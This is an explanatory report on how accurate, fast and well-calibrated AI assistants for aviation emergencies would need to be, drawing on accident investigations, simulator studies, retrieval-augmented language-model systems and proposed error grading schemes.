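# Reliability requirements for AI assistants in aviation emergencies

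## How crews handle emergencies and what an AI assistant would add

An AI assistant for aviation emergencies is software built on a learned model. When something goes wrong, it reads the aircraft's state, finds the procedure that applies and advises the crew, but it does not control the aircraft. The crew may be two airline pilots or a single pilot in a light aircraft. Researchers have built such assistants for flight simulators, and in 2026 companies were announcing AI products for real cockpits.

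No one has settled how accurate and fast an AI assistant must be, or how rarely it may fail, before a crew can rely on it. No regulator has set a single accuracy threshold, so any figure given for these systems comes from a rule written for other equipment, an experiment, or an assumption made for illustration. The requirements depend largely on how the assistant would fit into the work crews already do with checklists and automatic alerts.

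### One emergency, from alert to landing

On April 17, 2018, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380, a Boeing 737-700 with 149 people aboard, was climbing through 32,000 feet on its way from New York to Dallas when a fan blade in the left engine broke. A piece of the engine's cowling struck the fuselage beside a cabin window, the window came out, and the cabin lost pressure. The crew landed about 17 minutes after the failure. *Hole in the Fuselage* (Lacagnina, 2020) retells the accident from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report.

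The crew's first priority was flying the aircraft. It had rolled 41 degrees to the left, and the first officer, who had the controls, leveled the wings. The pilots pulled both engines back to idle, shut down the damaged one and began an emergency descent. According to the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019), they had secured the engine within 36 seconds. Pilots learn this order in training. Airbus' *Operations Golden Rules* (2022), a briefing note whose text dates from 2004, gives it as fly, navigate, communicate and manage, with emergency procedures under "manage".

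A few actions, called memory items, cannot wait for a checklist, so the crew must perform them from memory before opening any document. Airbus' *Editorial* (2025) mentions the memory items for loss of braking. An assistant that took forty seconds to produce advice would have been too late to help with securing the engine of Flight 1380.

Working out what had happened took longer. The captain first radioed that there was an engine fire, and she told the controller only in a later exchange that there was no fire now and that the aircraft was flying on one engine. While putting on their oxygen masks, the pilots had also been briefly unsure how to set the switch for the mask microphones, and a controller called three times in the meantime.

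The crew chose an airport well before they had finished the checklists. The captain asked for the closest one, and the controller suggested Harrisburg, but the captain preferred Philadelphia. The two airports were about equally far away and both had good visibility, but Philadelphia had four runways to Harrisburg's one and stronger fire and rescue services. The NTSB judged the choice appropriate.

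Once the first officer had firm control, the captain turned to the Quick Reference Handbook (QRH), which contains the crew's checklists for abnormal and emergency conditions. Company procedure assigned single-engine landings to the captain, so the pilots then swapped roles, and the first officer began the checklist for engine fire, severe damage or separation. The captain asked for a long final approach to allow time for the checklist. Then a flight attendant told the first officer over the interphone that a window was out and a passenger had gone partly through it. The captain shortened the approach. She also landed with less flap and more speed than the manual recommended because she was worried about controlling the damaged aircraft. The injured passenger died, and everyone else survived.

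According to FOX 4's *Safety board favors redesign of engine part on Boeing 737s*, the NTSB found that the crew had not performed every checklist for an engine failure or fire. The board's slides add that the crew completed items from memory and that this did not affect the outcome. A reviewer who compared the crew's actions strictly with the handbook would therefore fault them for omissions that, in the investigators' view, made no difference. The early landing, however, depended on word from the cabin about an injured passenger. An assistant connected only to the instruments would have had data on the loss of cabin pressure but not on the injury.

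### Who does what in the cockpit

The roles that the two pilots exchanged are standard airline practice. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, *AC 120-71B* (2017), says that one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring at every point in the flight. The pilot flying manages the flight path, stays engaged in it even when the autopilot is on, and hands over control before doing anything distracting. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The FAA considers it part of good monitoring to remember that a display may be wrong and to look for other evidence. An assistant that takes its data from the same sensors as the displays cannot supply that other evidence.

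In an emergency, the pilot monitoring does most of the reading and searching, and an assistant would share this work. The case for help is stronger where there is no second pilot. Puca and Guglieri (2024), in *Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations*, review research on flying airliners with one pilot, who would be the pilot flying from takeoff to landing. Automation, ground staff or both would take over the second pilot's tasks. Puca and Guglieri also warn that too much automation can add to a pilot's mental load.

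### Handbooks, alerts and electronic checklists

The light-aircraft counterpart of the QRH is the emergency section of the Pilot's Operating Handbook (POH), the aircraft's approved manual. Its procedures apply only to that aircraft type. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on light-aircraft emergencies, contrasts the single-engine Cessna 172S with the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. After an engine failure, the Cessna pilot may try a restart. The Piper pilot has to identify the failed engine, shut it down and feather its propeller (turn the blades edge-on to the air to cut drag).

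The FAA lists the common mistakes crews make with handbooks: overlooking an item, completing the wrong checklist, having trouble finding the right one, and losing their place after an interruption. Longer checklists require less memorization but take more time to read, so designers cannot prevent all of these mistakes by adding text.

Large aircraft already automate part of the search. Airbus's Electronic Centralized Aircraft Monitor (ECAM) gathers warnings from across the aircraft on shared screens. It displays faults when they occur and may also display the steps to remedy them, according to SKYbrary's *Electronic Centralized Aircraft Monitor (ECAM)* (2022). Boeing and other manufacturers have comparable alerting systems. Electronic checklists automate a little more. The FAA, in a separate circular, describes versions that open the relevant checklist when the aircraft detects a fault and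 sense when the crew has completed an item. In the system described in the patent *Electronic checklist system*, signals from the switch panels and data lines mark some items complete automatically, and the crew must tick off the rest with a cursor.

These systems follow rules that engineers set in advance, so a given fault message always brings up the same checklist. This consistency makes the systems hard for an AI assistant to improve on, at least for the faults they cover.

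They do not cover everything. The patent provides checklists for situations in which the aircraft gives no alert, but the crew has to recognise the condition first. Crews can also face too many alerts to handle quickly. When an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed in 2010, the aircraft produced more than 80 ECAM alerts, and dealing with them took over an hour, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *electronic centralised aircraft monitor*. The fixed rules also do not cover the decision about the rest of the flight. In the sequence described in SmartCockpit's *A340 ECAM Philosophy*, Airbus pilots work through the ECAM actions, review the aircraft's remaining status and announce that the actions are complete. Then they weigh landing distance, weather and operational needs, decide how to continue, and notify controllers and cabin crew. On an airliner, an assistant that can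 combine information from several places has most to add in these last steps. In a light aircraft with a paper handbook and no central alerting, it could help much earlier.

### Language models and retrieval

Most recent assistants are built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict how a passage of text continues. It writes replies in natural language the same way, one fragment at a time. It needs no prewritten rule for each combination of fault messages, so it can respond to a combination that no engineer foresaw. For the same reason, it can also produce a fluent instruction that appears in no manual. Researchers call this hallucination, and *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is difficult to spot without a separate check.

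Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common remedy. Software searches a set of documents, and the LLM answers from the passages found. The search matches meaning more than exact words. A second model converts the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the software picks the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. The LLM receives only these passages. If the relevant one is missing, the assistant can still answer from what the model learned in training, or it can abstain by replying that it cannot tell.

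### LeRAAT, a worked example

LeRAAT, which Schlichting and colleagues built at Stanford University, applies this method to an Airbus A320neo in the flight simulator X-Plane. A plug-in reads the simulated aircraft's ECAM messages and the states of its autopilot and autothrottle. The tool only monitors until a master warning, a master caution or a question from the pilot triggers it. The plug-in then sends the flight data and all ECAM messages to a relay server.

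The server puts the data into readable form, looks up runways and weather at nearby airports, and searches the manuals. The researchers had already converted the manuals from PDF to text, split the text into small overlapping chunks and stored each chunk in numerical form in a database. The search returns the ten chunks closest to the query. The server combines them with the flight data, alerts and airport information in a single prompt and sends it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model several generations old by 2026, with a standing instruction to answer concisely. The advice appears in a window on the simulator screen, or at a fixed place in the cockpit if the pilot is wearing a virtual-reality headset. The pilot can ask further questions, and the server keeps the earlier conversation for context.

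A search that always returns ten passages will return ten even when none of them applies. A long checklist may also span several passages, of which the search returns only some. Schlichting and colleagues do not report how often the returned passages included the right procedure, or how often they included all of it.

In a small evaluation of LeRAAT, three professional pilots flew two scenarios. In one, an A320neo cruising from Miami towards San Francisco developed a fuel imbalance between its wings. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and ranked diversion airports by runway length, weather and distance. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. LeRAAT advised the pilot to continue and land, despite weakened flight controls and brakes, because more systems might fail if the flight went on.

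All three pilots liked the tool, especially its comparison of nearby airports, and one who flies the A320 said that other systems lacked this kind of synthesis. They wanted voice instead of typed text, and more information on runway directions and official notices. Schlichting and colleagues also observed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, though they caution that this is not necessarily a measure of success. With three pilots, one of the two groups can have had only one member. The paper reports no accuracy score and does not measure how long the advice took to arrive, so it shows only that such a tool can be built and that a few pilots found it useful. The tool's developers expected the greatest benefit in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) and had begun a quantitative study there. Stanford and the US Air Force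 have also run a flight test.

### What companies were building in 2026

Few of the industry's projects directly concern emergency procedures, and most are announcements. Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026. According to Airbus (2026), the partners have in mind uses of AI in technical documentation, engineering and defence, but are only exploring applications on board aircraft, such as automatic object recognition. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists pilot assistance among the first applications Airbus is considering.

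For smaller aircraft, *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (Ryan, 2026) covers an October announcement of a cockpit with automation for single-pilot flying. *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile* (Daleo, 2026) describes a plan to transcribe controllers' spoken instructions in a widely used pilots' app. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) reports that more than a dozen companies were working on AI for cockpits and that some general-aviation products were already on sale. The examples include Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot; Daedalean's PilotEye, which detects collision hazards by vision; and PlaneDNA, which digitises maintenance records.

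FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, comes closer to emergency advice. It is meant to help a crew organise information, compare options and see where the uncertainty lies, while the pilot still makes the decision. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, lists it among ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's own rules for AI are still proposals, and reaching the final does not mean that the tool has been approved or that tests of it have been published.

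In a simulator trial, the German Aerospace Center, DLR (2025), gave seven two-pilot crews a related system, an app called Virtual Co-Pilot that helps choose an alternative airport after a technical problem. Eleven of the 14 pilots said it helped them decide more quickly, but DLR reports no decision times to confirm this. DLR also does not describe the app as using an LLM. None of the systems above appears to be approved to advise a crew in an emergency.

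### Four possible jobs

"Pilot assistance" can mean finding text, diagnosing, recommending or acting. Each requires a different level of reliability, because mistakes differ in the damage they do and in how likely the crew is to catch them.

The narrowest job for an assistant is finding text. The crew or the aircraft supplies the condition, such as severe engine damage on a 737, and the assistant returns the complete checklist for it, in order. The handbook contains the correct answer, and the crew can compare the checklist's title and conditions with what they see. Where a fixed rule already opens the electronic checklist, replacing that rule with an LLM that is right slightly less often would reduce reliability.

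The assistant diagnoses the problem from instruments, alerts and context. Yuan and colleagues describe a model that mistook an active electrical-fire warning for a leftover from a fire that was already out. After an error like that, even a perfect search retrieves the procedure for the wrong problem. The crew can catch the mistake only by repeating the analysis themselves, which uses up the time the assistant was supposed to save.

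Recommending means proposing a course of action, such as choosing Philadelphia over Harrisburg or continuing the approach to Seattle. Often the handbook doesn't contain the answer, and competent pilots may disagree about it. A sensible standard would be lenient about how an assistant ranks two good airports but very strict about whether it ever proposes one whose runway is too short.

An AI assistant that only advises leaves the crew to act, but the same models can operate controls if a developer connects them. Yuan and colleagues tested this in a simulated cockpit. They gave 12 LLMs the role of pilot monitoring in 73 emergency tasks, three times each, without the text of the pilot's operating handbook. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed the whole procedure without breaking a safety constraint in 72.6% of its runs, and did so on all three attempts in 53.4% of the tasks. It broke a safety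 constraint in about six of its 219 runs. Across all the models, two thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as restoring engine power, but left some other required item undone. A pilot reading the same steps as advice might notice the omission, but when the model moves the switches itself, the aircraft stays in the wrong configuration. Some actions are also hard to reverse. Airbus requires one pilot to confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as cutting off an engine's fuel, before the other moves the switch.

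## What counts as a correct analysis of the situation

A diagnosis is harder to score than a retrieved checklist because no handbook records what was wrong with a particular aircraft at a particular moment. In situational analysis, an assistant has to use instruments, alerts and context to detect that something is wrong, identify the cause and predict what follows. It may do one of these tasks well and another badly, which also makes scoring harder.

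This division resembles the three levels of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting how they will develop. Detection is narrower than Endsley's perception, though. A pilot also perceives many normal readings, and detection is only the judgment that a reading, or a combination of readings, is abnormal.

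### Who decides what the right answer is

Detection is the easiest part to score, at least in a simulator. Researchers know exactly when they made a hydraulic pump fail, so the assistant is right if it raises the alarm after that moment and within the time allowed. Slow faults also require a threshold. A fuel leak, for example, starts before anyone could reasonably notice it, so the test's designers must specify in advance how large a fuel imbalance the assistant should catch.

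It is difficult to decide how specific a cause the assistant must identify. The crew of Southwest Flight 1380 needed to know that the left engine was severely damaged, but not why the fan blade had broken. A workable rule is to accept a cause if it is specific enough for the crew to select the right procedure and no more specific than the evidence supports. In a simulator, the person who inserted the fault supplies the answer. For a past accident, examiners can use the investigators' findings after removing anything that nobody in the cockpit could have known. If the instruments fit two causes equally well, the correct answer names both. Pilots qualified on the aircraft type should agree on the acceptable answers before they see the assistant's, since a fluent reply could sway them.

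Whether a prediction comes true depends on what the crew does next. A warning that the aircraft will overrun the runway may be right and still not come true, because the crew heeds it. Examiners can therefore score a prediction only if it has a condition and a time limit, such as what will happen within the next ten minutes if the crew holds its course. Engineers can check such a prediction by running the simulator forward or by using the manufacturer's performance data. The outcome of one flight is weaker evidence, because a landing with a one-in-ten chance of an overrun usually ends on the runway, and an assistant that had called it safe would then look right.

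These rules are a proposal for testing, not a regulator's requirement.

### The Virtual Co-Pilot figures

*Virtual Co-Pilot* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives an early published measurement for V-CoP, a system meant for a pilot flying alone and separate from the German app of the same name. V-CoP uses a multimodal LLM, which handles other input besides text, to combine the pilot's instruction with live instrument data and retrieve the relevant manuals and procedures. In a preliminary case study, it reached 90.5% accuracy in situational analysis and 86.5% in retrieving procedure information.

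Li and colleagues do not say in their abstract how many cases they used, which model they tested, how they scored the answers or who judged them. The number of cases alone greatly affects how precise the accuracy estimate is. Nineteen right answers out of 21 and 181 out of 200 both round to 90.5%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 70% to 99% with 21 cases and from about 86% to 94% with 200.

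The two percentages are also not enough on their own to calculate how often the analysis and the retrieval were both right. If both percentages cover the same cases, the share is between 77% and 86.5%. If the researchers scored retrieval only where the analysis was already right, it is 0.905 × 0.865, or about 78%. The 90.5% probably does not measure detection, because the pilot's instruction is part of the input and the pilot had presumably noticed the trouble already.

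The models have also changed a lot since 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what current ones can do. In later work, Yuan and colleagues scored whole procedures, in which a misread aircraft state is one of several causes of failure. According to Stanford University (2026), the flight tests with the US Air Force were meant to measure how the assistant affected pilots' workload, decision-making and ability to diagnose system failures that are hard to interpret. These effects are closer to what matters in the end, because a correct diagnosis doesn't help if the pilot doesn't believe it.

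### Errors of different weight

Even a well-documented accuracy percentage would not show how the other answers fell short. Suppose two assistants each face 100 emergencies. The first gives the right cause 90 times and a wrong cause 10 times. The second gives the right cause 84 times, an incomplete answer 5 times and a wrong cause once, and it abstains 10 times. The first is more accurate, but it would start the crew on the wrong problem ten times as often.

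A wrong answer does more harm than no answer, because the crew must realize it is wrong before they can look for the right one. An incomplete answer can be nearly as harmful if the crew assumes it is complete. If the assistant declines to answer, the crew loses the time spent waiting but still has the instruments and handbook. The grades below are a proposed way to record these differences, and the examples are illustrative.

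| Severity | Error in the analysis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It prompts an action that could quickly make the aircraft unrecoverable | Reporting excessive speed when the aircraft is close to a stall |
| Serious | It names the wrong cause, or misses an emergency that needs prompt action | Blaming the healthy engine, as crews themselves have done |
| Moderate | It gives the right cause but omits a consequence that the crew needs later | Reporting a hydraulic failure without the longer landing distance |
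| Minor | It contains an inaccuracy that changes no action | Miscounting the computers that have failed |
| Depends on the time available | It withholds an answer | Abstaining on a fuel leak in cruise, or on a loss of control near the ground |

Examiners would report the number of errors in each row as well as the total. They would also have to grade each error in context, since the same mistake can be minor in cruise and critical on takeoff.

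### Air France 447: false airspeed data

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its autopilot disconnected. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the French investigation authority BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

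The crew noticed trouble as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and 11 seconds later the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds". They never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to switch off the automatic systems and fly by known values of pitch and thrust. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

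An assistant would have had trouble with the same evidence. The flight control computers had registered the sudden drop in measured speeds, but no ECAM message reported it. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control, and displayed a maximum speed without a minimum. The BEA thought this could lead a crew to fear flying too fast, and a language model reading the same lines might well conclude that excessive speed was the danger.

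Other data in the aircraft provided better evidence. The investigators recalculated the aircraft's Mach number from its ground speed, the wind and the air temperature, and the result agreed well with the valid recorded values. An assistant could make a similar check, which would be safer than only comparing the airspeed readings with one another. In 13 earlier airspeed failures on A330s and A340s that the investigators studied, crews twice re-engaged an autopilot when two readings agreed but were both wrong.

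The correct answer also changed within a minute. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the correct answer was that the airspeed readings were unreliable and the crew should hold a steady attitude. The investigators' simulation indicates that without inputs from the pilot flying, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have varied little. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. By the time the other displays had recovered, the aircraft was stalling and the crew urgently needed to lower the nose. An assistant still repeating its first diagnosis would have been describing a fault that had passed. Examiners therefore need to specify when each answer is correct.

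The stall warning was also misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and none of the pilots mentioned it. Then it stopped, although the stall continued. The warning depends on the measured angle of the airflow, which the computers reject when measured speed falls below 60 knots. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. An assistant that took the silence for a recovery would have made a critical error, even though every reading seemed to support that conclusion.

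The 13 earlier events also test the rule about how specific a cause must be. Four of those crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed. Two thought that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and the other two considered the speeds "erroneous rather than unreliable". In a wider set of 17 events, some crews explained that they had no doubt the speeds were wrong, so a procedure for doubtful speeds did not seem to apply. These crews would pass if they were graded only on identifying what had failed. Grading whether the diagnosis led to the procedure is a better test, and they would fail it. Even so, the error was not always dangerous, since all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits of speed and attitude.

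### Qantas 32: many alerts at once

Unlike the Air France crew, who had no alert that named the fault, the crew of Qantas Flight 32 had far more alerts than they could take in. On November 4, 2010, about four minutes after takeoff from Singapore with 469 people aboard, a turbine disc burst in the No. 2 engine of their four-engine Airbus A380. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traced the failure to a cracked oil pipe. The crew needed to know how far the damage extended and what still worked, not what had caused it.

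The first ECAM message was for an overheated turbine. A fire warning replaced it for a second or two, then the overheat message returned. While the crew was shutting the engine down, the screen displayed an engine failure message. A good analysis would have recognized that one event explained most of the messages. Debris had cut through the wing and damaged about 650 wires, some serving systems far from the engine. An assistant that treated each message as a new problem would have kept changing its diagnosis.

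The same wiring damage made some displays easy to misread. They listed two of the remaining engines as "degraded" and the third as running in an alternate mode. These labels mean that some air data or engine parameters are unavailable, and all three engines kept producing thrust until landing. An assistant that reported four failing engines would have made at least a serious error. The crew also tried to discharge both fire extinguisher bottles for the damaged engine and received no confirmation for either, but the ATSB lists only one as having lost its function. A careful assistant would have reported that the state of the bottles was unknown.

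The crew's fuel decisions are the hardest part to grade. The engine-failure procedure had included starting a fuel transfer, but when many more fuel messages appeared, the crew decided against further transfers because they did not trust the damaged system. One of the pilots had gone into the cabin, where a passenger who also flew for Qantas pointed out the leak on the tail camera view. From the lower deck, the pilot saw fuel trailing from the left wing. A test that expected the assistant to match every message to its listed action would count the crew's refusal as a mistake, but the investigators found that the crew had managed the event competently and in line with standard procedures. An assistant that could not see the wing could still have earned full marks by warning that the fuel system might be damaged and asking someone to look.

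Five pilots in the cockpit shared the work, and the initial procedures took about 50 minutes, somewhat less than the hour or more given in the encyclopedia entry cited earlier. The crew then had to predict whether the aircraft could stop on the runway with weakened brakes, fewer working spoilers and no lift devices on the leading edges of the wings. After some difficulty with the landing-distance software, they concluded that it could, and it stopped about 150 metres from the end. "The runway is long enough" would have been a correct prediction, but incomplete if it didn't mention how narrow the margin was.

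For an emergency like this, examiners should list the separate facts the crew needs, including the ones the instruments cannot settle, and grade the assistant on each. This would be better than grading it against a single label such as "engine failure".

### Why most alarms may be false

Tests built from emergencies can't measure how often an assistant raises a false alarm on a normal flight, because something is wrong in every test case. Real flights are uneventful almost all the time, so a monitoring assistant has thousands of hours in which it could raise one.

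Assume, purely for illustration, that a crew meets one emergency in 10,000 flight hours. The assistant detects 99% of emergencies and gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours it produces on average 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%.

A pilot who flew 800 hours a year would get a false alarm about every 15 months and a real one about every 12.5 years. Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms to one per 10,000 hours would raise it to about half. For nine in ten to be real, the assistant could give only one false alarm in roughly 91,000 hours.

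The BEA cites research in which people ignored warnings because they were rare and unreliable. The BEA also found that the A330's stall warning could sound briefly in turbulence once the aircraft had lost its normal protections, and that crews tended to dismiss it. The stall warning had sounded in nine of the 13 earlier airspeed failures. Users of an assistant with the false-alarm rate above could learn to distrust it before their first real emergency.

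The calculation applies only to an assistant that monitors continuously and speaks up unprompted. One that waits for a master warning or a pilot's question starts when trouble is already far more likely. It gives fewer false alarms of its own but does not help detect trouble.

### Calibration and abstention

An assistant can reduce the harm from its errors by stating accurately how confident it is. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. If only 60% are correct, it is overconfident, and a crew that trusts its stated confidence will check its diagnoses too little.

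An assistant can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated where it matters most. Suppose it makes 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence. It is right on 874 of 950 common faults (92%) but only 26 of 50 rare ones (52%). Because it is right 900 times in total, it appears perfectly calibrated, even though it is badly overconfident about rare faults. Examiners should check calibration separately for unfamiliar faults and for corrupted data like the data the Air France crew faced.

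Calibrated confidence also lets developers decide when the assistant should abstain. Let W be the harm from a wrong answer and A the harm from abstaining, and assume a right answer does no harm. If the assistant is right with probability p, answering causes an average harm of (1 − p) × W, so it is better than abstaining only when p is greater than 1 − A/W. If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as harmful as abstaining, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 95% confident. If the crew has little time and no other source of help, a wrong answer may be only twice as harmful as abstaining, and the threshold falls to 50%. These ratios are illustrative because no one has measured the harms for cockpit emergencies, but developers choose a threshold even if they never write one down.

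An assistant could avoid every error by never answering, so examiners need to measure both the share of cases it answers and its accuracy in those cases. Partial answers also deserve credit. On Air France 447, an assistant that reported "the airspeed readings cannot be trusted, cause unknown" would have told the crew enough to select the right procedure.

Researchers can also measure how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, which tests general knowledge rather than aviation. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

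This rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 60% would mean 18 wrong answers and 12 refusals, and a rate of 10% would mean three wrong answers and 27 refusals. A result on general knowledge may not carry over to an assistant that has the aircraft's manuals and live data, so a developer has to measure abstention on aviation cases, including some in which the correct response is that the data do not settle the question.

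## What counts as retrieving the right procedure

To retrieve the right procedure, an assistant has to find the one that applies to the aircraft in its current condition, then present it completely and in order. It can find the right procedure and still present it incorrectly, for example if the search returns the correct page but the language model omits a line from its reply.

Carrying out the procedure is a separate task, and the crew does it when the assistant only advises. Some researchers test models on it anyway, because a simulator can record every switch position. Published scores for finding a procedure, reproducing its text and carrying it out can all look like "procedure accuracy", but a high score on one task is weak evidence of skill at the others.

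### Six retrieval errors

The table gives an example of each error and a proposed way to measure it. All the examples except the outdated revision come from the light-aircraft handbooks that Yuan and colleagues used for AeroCopilotBench.

| Error | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong procedure | Shutting down an engine because its propeller is turning too fast, when the manual keeps it running | Share of cases in which the first procedure returned is an acceptable one |
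| Wrong aircraft variant or manual revision | Returning last year's version of the right checklist | Share of returned procedures that match the aircraft and its current manual |
| Missing step | Leaving the standby battery on during an electrical fire | Required steps returned ÷ all required steps |
| Wrong order | Opening the cabin vents before the fire is out | Share of required before-and-after pairs that the assistant reverses |
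| Wrong branch | Switching off the second avionics circuit in cloud, where the manual keeps it on | Share of decision points at which the assistant follows the correct branch |
| Invented step | Closing an engine cooling flap that the manual says to open | Returned steps with no basis in the manual ÷ all returned steps |

The cooling flap step was altered, so it counts as both a missing instruction and an invented one. Scoring should allow some variation in order because crews can safely swap many steps. Yuan and colleagues accept any sequence that respects the manual's restrictions. This is fairer than comparing line numbers, since one extra line at the top would put every later line out of place.

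Averaging scores across steps can hide a serious weakness. An assistant that returned 11 of the 12 steps in every checklist would score 92% on steps without ever returning a complete checklist. Examiners should also report the share of procedures returned without errors.

A search by meaning is poorly suited to catching the wrong revision, because two versions of a checklist that differ in one speed have nearly the same meaning and so nearly the same numerical representation. It is safer for ordinary software to exclude every document that does not apply to the aircraft before the search begins. Any remaining error of this sort would then point to a fault in the document records, which engineers can find without testing the language model.

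### Quoting or paraphrasing the approved text

In LeRAAT, the simulator assistant that Schlichting and colleagues built, the language model rephrases the passages that the search finds. The reply can therefore be short, leave out branches that do not apply, and combine two procedures when two systems have failed. But rephrasing any line can also drop a condition or change "open" to "closed", and the crew could catch that error only by opening the manual.

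Researchers working on maintenance manuals have developed stricter methods, partly because of regulations. Jo (2026) explains in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* that maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) technicians must read the certified manual itself, even if a rewritten version has the same meaning. In Jo's system, a search by meaning selects 50 candidate tasks, and an LLM ranks them using only their titles, identifiers and chapter headings. The LLM returns the ranking as a list of numbers, and if the list is invalid, the software uses the original ranking. The LLM never sees or writes the steps, so it cannot change them. The technician opens the chosen task in the official viewer.

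*SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025) has the LLM choose an excerpt. The LLM receives passages with numbered words and replies with a document identifier and the positions of the excerpt's first and last words. A small program then copies out the excerpt. On 100 questions about a light aircraft's maintenance manual, this method controlled hallucination better than ordinary RAG.

An LLM that copies its answer word for word from the source can still choose the wrong passage or stop too soon. One test question asks how to clean the fuel strainer, and the expected extract is "with compressed air". That answers the question, but a checklist extract that stopped at the main action would leave the crew without the remaining steps.

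The best unit to quote in an emergency is probably the whole checklist. Developers would store each checklist as one record, the LLM would return only the record's identifier, and the software would display the approved text. Steps could then be missing, invented or out of order only if the stored record was wrong, and engineers can check those records line by line before any flight. The assistant could still open the wrong checklist or point to the wrong branch.

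This design prevents the assistant from merging procedures, an ability crews might value most when several systems fail at once. The assistant could still provide some of that help by commenting beside the approved text, as long as the crew can tell which words are the manufacturer's.

### Tests on real manuals

Jo's test is the largest of those on real manuals. It covers 8,229 tasks from public indexes of Boeing 737 maintenance and fault-isolation manuals. GPT-4o wrote search queries for each task, and Jo added versions with typing errors, for a total of 49,643 queries. Keyword search put the right task first 47% of the time and in the top five 73% of the time. Search by meaning raised these figures to 61% and 85%. When an LLM ranked the candidates, the figures rose to 73% to 79% and 90% to 92%, depending on the model.

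Jo mainly measures whether the right task appears in the top five results, because technicians routinely compare five to ten similar tasks before choosing. A crew in an emergency has little time to do that, so it matters more whether the right procedure ranks first, and even the best model got this wrong about one time in five. A cockpit handbook has far fewer procedures to confuse, which should help. But Jo's queries describe a task that is already known, while a crew may know only the symptoms.

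Ten licensed technicians also tried the system, making 197 searches in English and Korean. The right task appeared in the top five results in 86.3% of searches and in the top ten in 90.9%. One technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove" and did not find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". Pilots under pressure are also likely to abbreviate. In the larger test, tasks with nearly identical titles but different contents caused repeated errors because the index contained titles and headings but no steps.

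Manuals also contain diagrams and boxed warnings that text-only systems can lose. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, tested a system that retrieves pages of the Cessna 172 maintenance manual and passes them to a model that can read images. Recall at five, the share of relevant material found in the first five pages returned, was 93.37%. The system's answers had 87.20% "semantic similarity" to the reference answers.

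The second figure, 87%, measures semantic similarity, or how close two texts are in meaning, rather than the share of answers that were correct. "Cowl flap open" and "cowl flap closed" can score as similar because they are about the same part and the same sort of action. Word error rate can understate the mistake just as much, since replacing "open" with "closed" in a 40-word checklist gives a rate of only 2.5%. An exact-match test would catch the change, and it is a reasonable standard for any system presented as quoting its source.

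The evidence on pilots' own documents is thinner. *A question-answering system for aircraft pilots' documentation* (2020) compared a search tool called Smart Librarian with the keyword search in pilots' electronic manuals. Participants found Smart Librarian more helpful for complex tasks, which required them to consult at least two parts of the manual. The study was designed to measure perceived usefulness, and people can find a tool useful without noticing that it has left out a step.

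### How errors combine across stages

An assistant that diagnoses the problem and then retrieves the procedure has to get both right. Li and colleagues report that V-CoP scored 90.5% for situational analysis and 86.5% for retrieval. If the two stages are independent, it would get both right 78.3% of the time, the figure mentioned earlier. But if the 86.5% already covers the whole chain from cockpit data to procedure, multiplying the two figures would count the diagnostic errors twice. Retrieval after a correct diagnosis would then succeed 95.6% of the time (0.865 ÷ 0.905), assuming that a wrong diagnosis never leads to the right procedure. The published figures are therefore consistent with retrieval failing once in seven attempts or once in 23, and a developer would need to know which rate is correct before deciding which stage to improve.

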